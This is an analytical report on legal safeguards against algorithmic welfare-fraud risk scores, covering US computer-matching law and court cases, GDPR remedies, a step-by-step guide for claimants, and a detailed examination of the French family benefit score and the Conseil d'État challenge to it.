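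Some of these students had probably claimed a grant they were not entitled to, and the rule lets them keep it. A municipality's taxpayers may also object to paying assistance to someone with undeclared property. But without the rule, an agency could discriminate and keep all the money it recovered. Allowing a new, lawful investigation reduces the problem in individual cases like Almelo, but it is less practical for thousands of students, because inspectors would have to establish their living arrangements years later.

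### The American duty to verify a match

The United States has had a law against acting on unverified computer matches since 1988. Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act partly because it was concerned that people could lose benefits through inaccurate data. Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, traces computer matching back to at least 1977, when a federal department compared payroll records with a list of welfare recipients to find government employees receiving improper payments.

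The Act requires a written agreement for each matching programme, an analysis of costs and benefits, and approval by a board within the agency. Before the agency denies, reduces or stops a benefit because of a match, it must also:

1. independently verify the information
2. notify the person of its findings and of how to contest them
3. wait until the programme's deadline for a response has passed, or 30 days if there is none.

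To verify a record, the agency must confirm, where relevant, the amount of income or property, whether the person could use it, and when they had it. Checking that the computer copied a figure correctly is not enough. If a bank record shows $20,000 in Ms Visser's name, for example, the money may belong to her father. The requirement to check dates would also have exposed the error in Robodebt, since an annual total does not show when someone earned the money.

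The Social Security Administration (1997) instructs its staff to verify matched data independently unless the agency's Data Integrity Board has decided that this is unnecessary. The law permits this exception only for data on a person's identity and the amount of benefits another agency pays them, and only if the board has a high degree of confidence in the data.

The Act does not cover matches between state agencies without federal involvement or matches with private companies' data. An agency that compares only its own records is also largely exempt, according to the text of the Act published by the US Department of Justice. Ortiz lists further exceptions for certain law enforcement and anti-fraud work, and reports that agencies have interpreted the Act's scope differently. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

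These rules are hard to apply to a risk score. No one can verify a 38% probability of overpayment in an individual case, because it is an estimate, not a fact about the person. An agency covered by the Act would have to verify the information it uses to cut the benefit, such as undeclared wages. But the Act does not prevent the agency from using a poor score to decide whom to investigate.

### What American court cases have achieved

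Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, analysed 71 federal and state court dockets (records of a case's documents and rulings) concerning disability, unemployment and food benefits. The systems departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or inherent limitations distorted the translation of legal rules into calculations. Gules-Guctas considers this a problem of governance as well as technology, and argues that agencies cannot solve it by correcting individual errors afterwards.

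Court dockets are a good source because lawsuits can force agencies to disclose how a risk-scoring system works. But dockets cover only disputes that somebody took to court, so they cannot show how often such systems make mistakes.

The wider record on which legal claims succeed is mixed. The most important claim is due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, the government has had to give people notice and a hearing before it ends their welfare benefits. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson, Shetty et al., 2020) reviews ten years of lawsuits, including some in which courts found that people had lost benefits with inadequate notice or none. A judge can reach that conclusion by reading the letter the person received, without understanding the algorithm.

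In *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Gules-Guctas (2023) concluded from interviews, court opinions and expert reports that ordinary benefit hearings were futile for examining the system itself. People needed persistence to discover what had gone wrong, and the possibility of a due process claim was critical.

Michigan's MiDAS system shows how slowly such claims can work. Gilman reports that from October 2013 to August 2015 it accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud without any human involvement. Like Robodebt, it averaged earnings, here over a quarter. It posted questions to online accounts that many people no longer used and treated failure to reply within ten days as fraud. Most people learned of the accusation only after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

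Michigan's auditors later reviewed over 22,000 of the accusations and found that 93% did not involve fraud. Judges in individual hearings had repeatedly criticised the agency's evidence, but the agency continued until 2015, when it faced a class action, federal pressure and press coverage. In a 2017 settlement it agreed to have a human review each accusation. The people affected had to wait until 2024 for a $20 million settlement in another class action.

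In a third case, *Cahoo*, the judges refused to let the claimants sue as a class because their experiences differed too much. Two contractors paid the few remaining claimants $180,000 in all. The state officials escaped liability because a federal appeals court saw "collection issues for prior payments, not a termination of current benefits", and held that the right to due process in that situation was not clearly established. This distinction matters for risk scores because they often lead to demands to repay old overpayments.

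A challenge to how an agency adopted its system can succeed more quickly, but the victory may not last. Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm that set how many hours of home care disabled people received. The claimants lost an average of 43% of their hours. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment, but it did not decide whether the algorithm allocated enough care. The agency then reintroduced the same algorithm through an emergency rule, which the court upheld in 2019.

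### Four ways to challenge the system in Europe

European claimants can complain to a regulator, sue for damages or ask an organisation to act for them. An organisation may also be able to challenge the law that authorises the score. The table compares the results.

| Route | What the challenger needs | What it can deliver | What it cannot deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a data protection authority (GDPR Article 77) | Reason to think that the office misused her data | An investigation, an order to disclose or stop, and perhaps a fine | The repayment of a benefit, or damages |
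| Claim for damages (Article 82) | A breach, actual harm and a link between them | Money for the person harmed | A general ban on the system |
| Representative action (Article 80) | A suitable non-profit organisation and usually people's authorisation | Complaints or lawsuits on behalf of many people | Damages for people who have not authorised it, under this article |
| Challenge to the law | An organisation or person whom the court will admit, and a conflict with higher law | The end of the score's legal basis | Compensation or a new decision for each claimant |

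Complaining to a regulator is free, and the regulator can demand files that a claimant would never see. Computable reports that the Dutch regulator found DUO's processing discriminatory and therefore unlawful. A student can cite such a finding in an appeal, but the regulator cannot decide whether the student was entitled to a grant. A regulator also does not have to fine every breach, or even reach a verdict, as the Swedish inquiry into the sick-child benefit score showed.

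In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that a person seeking damages must prove not only a breach of the GDPR but also that it harmed them. The harm can be emotional as well as financial, and it need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. An authority can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

Suppose an office illegally uses Ms Visser's medical data in a score and then suspends her benefit for two months, although she is entitled to it. Bank charges for unpaid rent would be a clear financial loss, but she would have to show that the illegal use of her data led to the suspension. If inspectors would have checked her anyway, the office could argue that the breach made no difference. For most people, the likely award would not justify the cost of suing individually.

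With a flat payment, students do not have to prove their distress. According to *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (Boomsma, 2026), the Dutch government planned to pay €2,000 in damages to each student whom DUO had fined. That may be too little for someone who dropped out of university because of a false accusation.

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain or sue for them. The organisation can also claim damages on their behalf if national law allows it. Article 80(2) lets countries permit organisations to act without authorisation, though not to claim damages. This matters for risk scores because people who do not know that an office has profiled them cannot authorise anyone to object. National law may offer wider collective actions, as the Netherlands has done for damages since 2020.

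### Why the SyRI claimants did not need a victim

The organisations that challenged SyRI asked whether the legislation protected everyone whose data it allowed the State to link. As interest groups, they did not have to find someone whom a risk report had harmed. A claim for damages, by contrast, concerns what an office did to a particular person.

Article 8 also made this easier. The State accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so it had to justify the interference. The judges could see from the legislation which safeguards were missing. These omissions affected every potential project, whether or not an official had made a mistake.

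The burden of proof therefore worked in the claimants' favour, and SyRI's secrecy counted against the State. In a damages case, that secrecy would have made it hard for a person to prove that the system had caused her loss. In return, the claimants had to accept a remedy that ended the system but compensated no one it might have harmed.

Not every country allows such a case. Federal courts in the United States require anyone who sues to show a concrete injury. English courts can hear a case from a campaign group with a sufficient interest in the matter. They can annul regulations made under an Act of Parliament, but they cannot strike down the Act itself. They can only declare it incompatible with human rights and leave Parliament to change it. In France, campaign groups have challenged the family benefit score, and the case is pending.

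### What a claimant or adviser can ask for

The steps below start with the simplest requests. Appeal periods continue to run while an office looks for documents, so a claimant should submit a short appeal on time and add details later.

1. **The complete file (all countries).** Ask for the evidence, the calculation, notes of interviews and the source of each record. People in the EU and Britain can use the right of access to personal data. In the Netherlands, the authority must also make the documents available before a hearing on an objection. American claimants can ask for their file before a hearing, and Australians can use freedom of information law.

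2. **Reasons for the decision and the selection (EU, Britain).** Ask which rule and facts the office relied on, whether it used a score, and which data raised that score. In Britain, request the written explanation of the decision. In France, ask for the rules of the algorithm as well. The French website Espace de droits offers claimants tools for such requests and for appeals.

3. **An internal review.** The usual period is six weeks in the Netherlands, two months in France and one month in Britain. Australians can ask Services Australia for a review. In the United States, the decision letter gives the deadline for requesting a hearing.

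4. **Continued payment.** In many American programmes, benefits continue if the claimant asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, though she may have to repay them if she loses. In the Netherlands, she can ask a judge for a temporary order. Elsewhere, ask the office to pause recovery during the appeal.

5. **Proof for the right person and period (all countries).** Ask the office to show when someone earned the money and who could use it. An annual average is not enough if the benefit depends on fortnightly income. In the United States, ask whether the matching Act applies, how the agency verified the match and when it sent the required notice.

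6. **Exclusion of the evidence (Netherlands).** Ask for the selection criteria at each step and the number of people from each group who remained. If the answers suggest discrimination, or the authority cannot explain its choice, ask the judge to disregard the resulting evidence. For a home visit, ask how the authority can prove informed consent.

7. **An appeal to a court or tribunal.** In the Netherlands, this means the district court and then the Central Appeals Tribunal. British claimants go to the First-tier Tribunal and Australians to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The French court depends on the benefit. Put the argument about entitlement first, because it can succeed even if the judge considers the score irrelevant.

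8. **An investigation by the data protection authority (EU, Britain).** Describe the data, the suspected breach and any refusal to explain the score. Ask for a specific order, such as deleting inaccurate data, as well as a general inquiry. A complaint does not extend the deadline for an appeal.

9. **Compensation.** In the EU and Britain, keep evidence of bank charges, debts, medical treatment and distress, and of how the unlawful processing caused them. In the United States, ask a legal aid organisation about a due process claim or an existing class action. Australia's new Robodebt settlement is open only to people who registered by 15 May 2026.

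10. **A court claim against the system.** In the Netherlands and France, contact an organisation that can challenge the rules or practice for everyone affected. In Britain, consult a lawyer early, since a claim for judicial review must normally start promptly and within three months. In the United States, the adviser will need a client with a concrete injury and should ask for changes to notices and verification as well as money.

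## The French family benefit score: the tests applied to a system in use

The French family benefit score is one of the few systems in use to which all of these tests can be applied, because its formula is public. Cnaf, the national fund that directs the local family benefit offices, introduced the current version in January 2026 and published its variables, weights and code. Fifteen organisations had already asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring.

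### What the score looks for

Cnaf fitted the previous model, which dates from 2018, to files from October 2015 to March 2017. The model's weights therefore did not reflect the 2019 reform of the top-up for low earners or the 2021 reform of housing benefit.

The new model still targets overpayments of at least €600 over at least six months. CAF explains that the minimum duration excludes mistakes that would have resolved themselves without an inspector. Benefits have risen with inflation since 2018, so the same kind of mistake now reaches €600 sooner and the target covers more households.

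The score ignores underpayments. Cnaf's reason is that about 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. That is a good reason to look for overpayments first, but a household that has been underpaid by €1,000 gets no priority for a check that could help it.

The 12,000 files used to build the model come from two annual surveys, each of 6,000 randomly chosen households, covering October 2021 to March 2023. France's national audit court examines these surveys closely when it certifies the fund's accounts. In 18% of the files, inspectors found an overpayment of the kind the model targets. If that share still holds, about 2.5 million of the 13.8 million households have such an overpayment.

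Cnaf will keep the weights fixed for several years instead of updating them with the results of new checks. This prevents the model from drifting towards the groups that inspectors check most, but the model will gradually become outdated, as its predecessor did.

### Which facts count

Cnaf considered using a sensitive fact only if there was a reason in benefit law why it would lead to overpayments. Sex and address failed this test. The ages of children passed, since several benefits stop when a child reaches a certain age. Nationality could have passed, because the law sets conditions for foreign nationals, but Cnaf excluded it as too sensitive.

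Cnaf also left out claimants' visits to its website, their phone calls and exchanges of documents, and any past checks or disputes. It was willing to include disability benefits, but they added too little to the prediction. These rules would have excluded many of the 315 variables in Rotterdam's model.

The model has two formulas because a check can go back two years. The first, with 17 variables, covers the months before the offices began to pre-fill income declarations, and the second, with 11, covers the months since. The final score is an average of the two, weighted by the number of months each covers. The second formula will replace the first completely in March 2027.

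Pre-filling allowed Cnaf to drop eight variables, including the amount of RSA (the minimum income benefit) and what a household's children do. It kept nine and added two. Better payment data can thus reduce the need for profiling.

One of the new variables, however, multiplies the odds by 2.9 if a claimant has lowered the pre-filled income in at least two quarterly declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and a specialised unit has not examined the changes. Employers can report income incorrectly, so a claimant who corrects the pre-filled figures may raise her own risk score. Cnaf could prevent this by examining such corrections before using them in the score.

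The weight of this variable is also uncertain. The audited files predate pre-filling, so Cnaf had to estimate the variable's effect from differences between what people had declared and what employers had reported. That estimate may not apply to pre-filled forms, because someone who changes a pre-filled figure may have better grounds for doing so than someone who simply entered a low one.

Another variable, the one for maintenance payments in the older formula, is less relevant than its name suggests. It multiplies the odds by 1.9 for any household that declared whether it received maintenance, whatever the answer. Households that made no declaration avoid the factor, apparently because they do not file quarterly income returns. Cnaf could have replaced this detail of family life with a yes-or-no variable for whether the household files returns.

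### One household's score

Take an invented couple with a 20-year-old son. The father works, the mother has no job, and the son has a small part-time job. They receive €470 a month, of which €270 is the top-up for low earners. The older formula contains these factors:

| Fact | Factor | Cnaf's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The partner has no job | 1.3 | The couple may forget to report that she has started work |
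| A child over 19 lives in the household | 1.5 | The child may earn too much to count as a dependant, and some benefits end at about this age |
| Benefits average €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | Larger payments make an overpayment of €600 more likely |
| The top-up averages more than €250 a month | 2.7 | The household has to make complicated income declarations every quarter |

Multiplying the factors gives 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 2.7 = 7.9. The couple's odds of a large, long overpayment are therefore 7.9 times those of a reference household, for which every factor is 1.

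The real score would be higher, because people who receive the top-up have to file quarterly returns, which adds the factor of 1.9 and brings the total to 15. The son's job has a factor of 1, and the example assumes that the parents' income does too.

Converting this into a probability also requires the reference household's odds, which CAF's list of factors does not include. A reference probability of about 5% seems plausible, since 7% of the audited households without a maintenance declaration met the target. The table shows how much the resulting probability depends on this assumption.

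| Assumed probability for a reference household | With the four facts (× 7.9) | With the quarterly returns as well (× 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 32% |
| 5% | 29% | 44% |
| 7% | 37% | 53% |

If the reference probability is 5%, the reference odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 15 gives 0.79, which corresponds to a probability of 44% (0.79 / 1.79), so more than half of such households would have no overpayment of this kind. A couple who both work, earn at least twice the minimum wage and receive less than €200 a month in benefits would have a probability of about 2%.

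### What the checks found in 2024

In 2024, when the 2018 model was still in use, the offices found fraud in 7% of the 166,000 checks that the score prompted. These cases, about 11,600 in all, made up 26% of all the fraud the offices found, although the score prompted only about 6% of the checks carried out by staff.

This comparison probably overstates the model's performance. A third of its checks took place on site, where inspectors have more powers and more time, so they would be more likely to establish fraud however they had chosen the households. The figures also do not show how many of the 166,000 checks found an overpayment. If random checks would find an overpayment that met the target in about 18% of files, the score has to do clearly better than that to justify its use.

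For the new model, Cnaf intends to measure how many checked households meet the target, and to compare the result with random selection and with choosing the households that receive the most money. Even a perfect score would have a limited effect, because at the 2024 rate inspectors could reach fewer than 7% of the estimated 2.5 million households in a year.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

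The organisations that sued include La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and an association of social workers. Their lawyer, Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, filed the *Requête introductive d'instance*, the initial application in case 498440, in October 2024. The organisations had asked Cnaf's director to repeal the decision to use the score, and the director had not replied. French law treats such silence as a refusal, and they are asking the court to annul that refusal.

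Ten more organisations joined in November 2025, including trade unions and European rights groups. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the monthly scores use data on more than 32 million people. It also says that receiving disability benefits raises the score, but this is no longer true of the new model.

Cnaf and the responsible minister asked the court to dismiss the case. Their arguments are known mainly from passages their opponents quote, so the full defence may be stronger than it appears.

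#### Is the score an automated decision?

The organisations rely on the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Cnaf replies that inspectors decide whom to check. It produced a table showing that they had not checked 37% of the people with the highest scores within 12 months. In Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en réplique*, the organisations' reply of December 2025, the same table supports the opposite conclusion:

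| Score | Checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

The score clearly influences who gets a check, but 63% is well short of the "almost all cases" in which German banks refused a loan. The effect may be stronger than the national average suggests, because each local office has its own list and capacity, so a score that leads to a check in one town may not in another. Some people with high scores may also have been exempt because of a recent check. At the time, Cnaf required a gap of 12 or 18 months between checks prompted by the score, which it extended to 24 months in March 2026.

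The organisations have better evidence from Cnaf's own ethics committee. In Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations* of January 2026, they quote minutes according to which inspectors check nearly all the households in the top 1% of scores. One per cent of claimant households is about 138,000, so these households would account for most of the checks that the score prompts. The inspector's decision whether to check them may therefore make little difference.

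Cnaf also argues that a check merely requires people to answer an inspector's requests. The organisations reply that inspectors can visit homes, read documents and question neighbours. The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, agreed that a check can be intrusive and stigmatising, and rejected the claim that it has no significant effect.

French law allows some automated administrative decisions, but the organisations say this exception does not apply. They argue that a score is a "decision" under the GDPR because of its effect on people, but not an administrative decision under French law, since nobody signs it or notifies the household. Cnaf argues that Article 22 does not apply at all because the score is preparatory. The organisations have the stronger argument on this point, because the EU's Court of Justice defines "decision" independently of national law.

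The organisations add that a score with no significant influence on checks would be useless, and therefore unnecessary under data protection law. This argument is too broad, since it would class every useful selection tool as an automated decision. A list can help inspectors find mistakes and still leave them a real choice.

#### Is it proportionate?

The parties disagree about what the score is for. Cnaf defends it in court as a way to fight fraud, but its technical note describes the resulting checks as a search for mistakes. The organisations argue that the score should be judged by the second purpose, and that this purpose justifies less intrusion because French constitutional law recognises fighting benefit fraud as an objective, but not recovering mistaken payments.

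Correct payment is still a legitimate aim, so the disagreement matters more for what inspectors may do. Questioning a couple's neighbours is harder to justify if the couple most likely misread a form.

The organisations also object to variables in older versions of the score, such as the number of times a claimant logged in to the website or sent an email. In February 2025 Cnaf told the court that its variables were directly linked to the purpose. Less than a year later it introduced a model without any of this behavioural data, which makes it hard to believe that the data were necessary.

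The organisations suggest using random checks instead, or targeting serious fraud with criteria that people have worked out from known schemes. Cnaf answers that the score makes better use of a limited number of inspectors. The organisations reply that efficiency alone cannot justify the intrusion, and that the GDPR puts the burden of proof on Cnaf. Cnaf could start by publishing the share of checks that found an overpayment.

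#### Does it discriminate?

The most damaging evidence is a study that Cnaf's statisticians prepared for the ethics committee in October 2025. The organisations obtained it and quoted these results for the 2018 model:

| Group | Share of all claimant households | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of checks prompted by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA recipients | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Recipients of the top-up for low earners | 33% | 56% | 56% |
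| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mothers | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| Households with one adult, a foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |

According to the organisations, nearly all of these disparities persist in the 2026 model. Cnaf replied that the study was not reliable or significant, which is a weak objection because the figures are Cnaf's own and cover all claimants in 2024. Cnaf argued more convincingly that any score for means-tested benefits reflects income, and that random selection would put more pressure on other groups, such as households with no income.

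As with the Swedish score, some groups may really have more overpayments. CAF's published figures allow a rough test for two of them. Recipients of the top-up account for about 60% of the files that met the target among the 12,000 audited, which is roughly in line with their 56% share of checks. RSA recipients account for only about 30% of the files that met the target, but for 51% of the checks.

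The comparison combines different years and slightly different definitions, and a score that works will overrepresent high-risk groups at the very top of its ranking. Even so, Cnaf should have to explain the gap for RSA recipients. It could run the same test for single mothers and foreign nationals, because the random sample should contain hundreds of each. Cnaf's technical note does not report how many of them met the target.

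In October 2025 the ombudsman found, according to the organisations' quotations from its opinion, that Cnaf had not shown that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate. La Quadrature du Net overstates this finding when it says the ombudsman "confirmed" serious discrimination, because the ombudsman found that Cnaf had failed to rule out indirect discrimination. In the passage the organisations quote, the ombudsman also calls sound management of public money and the fight against fraud legitimate, although the organisations claim it saw no proof of a legitimate aim.

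The outcome may therefore depend on which side bears the burden of proof. Under a French law of 2008, someone who presents facts that suggest discrimination can shift that burden to the other side. Cnaf says this rule applies only if an identified victim sues. The organisations cite EU rulings that let associations rely on it without an identified victim, and the ombudsman thought their evidence was enough to shift the burden. If the judges agree, Cnaf will need much better figures than it has published.

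The organisations also argue that the new formula discriminates directly, because it raises the score for facts such as having a child over 19 or receiving RSA intermittently. Cnaf replies that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. Its opponents accept this, but object to reusing the facts to choose whom to check.

Their reasoning would rule out almost any risk score for family benefits. It also relies too much on the weights of individual factors, which show the effect of one fact when all others stay the same. Confirming that a student is keeping a flat over the summer multiplies the odds of meeting the target by 1.8, yet only 17% of these households met it, about the same as everyone else. Foreign nationals are overrepresented even though the formula contains nothing about nationality. The results for whole groups are therefore better evidence than the weights.

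#### Which model will the judges assess?

When the organisations sued, they had only the 2010 and 2014 versions of the model. Cnaf had refused to release the 2018 version, and the French commission on access to documents had agreed that disclosure could help people commit fraud. Cnaf published the new model on 15 January 2026, but five days later it was still defending the secrecy of the old one in court.

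The organisations want the judges to order Cnaf to produce the 2018 model, and to give the organisations the benefit of the doubt if Cnaf refuses. They have also asked the judges, in case they find nothing wrong with that model, to end the scoring from January 2026 because of the new model. Without this second request, Cnaf could lose over a model it has already replaced and keep using the new one.

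The organisations also want the Conseil d'État to put questions to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answers would apply in every member state. They expected a public hearing in spring 2026. By early December, no report of a hearing, judgment or referral had been found, so the case is apparently still pending.

### How the score compares with SyRI

The French score avoids several of the faults that the Hague judges found in SyRI, but it affects far more people.

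| Test | SyRI | French score since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Combating abuse of benefits, taxes and labour law | Finding overpayments of at least €600 that last at least six months |
| Data | Up to 17 categories from many agencies, with the selection secret | 17 and 11 published variables, nearly all from benefit files |
| People scored | Residents of five project areas | All 13.8 million claimant households, every month |
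| Prior review | Advice from a group of participating agencies | Cnaf's own impact assessment and an advisory ethics committee |
| Explanation | Secret indicators and model | Published formula, with a reason for each variable |

**Purpose.** Cnaf's target is specific enough to rule out some data, which was hardly true of SyRI's purposes. A judge can ask how a child's age might lead to a €600 overpayment, and Cnaf has an answer. But SyRI had a statute, whereas the organisations argue, as a last resort, that the French score has no legal basis at all. The data protection authority approved the score in 2010, but they say this approval lost its legal force when the GDPR took effect. Cnaf's target also protects people less than one set in legislation would, because it is in a technical note that Cnaf can change without asking anyone.

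Each of SyRI's data categories could contain dozens of facts, whereas each variable in the French score is a single fact, and Cnaf needs most of these anyway to pay benefits. The Hague judges worried mainly that nobody had assessed what many agencies' files revealed together, which hardly applies here. However, Cnaf calculates roughly 1,000 scores for each check that follows. It could at least stop scoring households that are exempt from checks because they were checked recently.

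Choosing variables carefully also does not protect people whom Cnaf checks for other reasons, such as a police request. La Quadrature du Net has documented such requests about "yellow vest" protesters arrested at a demonstration.

**Proportionality.** SyRI's projects produced almost nothing, while the French score accounts for a quarter of the fraud that Cnaf's offices detect. The Dutch judges did not require proof that SyRI worked, so a French court that followed them would probably accept that Cnaf's score is useful. The burden the score places on single parents and RSA recipients is a more serious problem. The Hague court could only point to a risk of bias because it had no figures, but the French judges have figures from Cnaf itself.

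**Prior review.** Cnaf wrote an impact assessment for the new model, but its technical note mentions the assessment in half a sentence and gives none of the conclusions. Cnaf also consulted the ethics committee it had set up in March 2025. The committee influenced the plans for monitoring the model, and one member prompted an extra analysis of the variable on parents' employment.

The committee is not fully independent, though. Those expected at its October 2025 meeting included the vice-president of Cnaf's board as well as a lecturer in public law, according to the minutes (Cnaf, 2025). The French score therefore still lacks the independent review that the Hague judges wanted.

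Cnaf sent the committee the study of who gets checked. Some of the organisations suing Cnaf have seats on that committee, and the study became their best evidence in court. SyRI's steering group would never have given litigants evidence in this way.

**Explanation.** Outsiders can check the French model and its variables, which they could never do with SyRI. Fifteen days after Cnaf published the variables, the organisations sent the court a list of objections to individual ones. Because Cnaf also gave its reasons for each variable, people can argue about whether a fact is relevant, which they could not do with a list of weights alone.

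The publication is less useful to a household that faces a check. The couple in the example could work out roughly why they have a high score, but only if they know that the score prompted the visit. An inspector might instead have come because of a mismatch in their records, a tip or a random draw.
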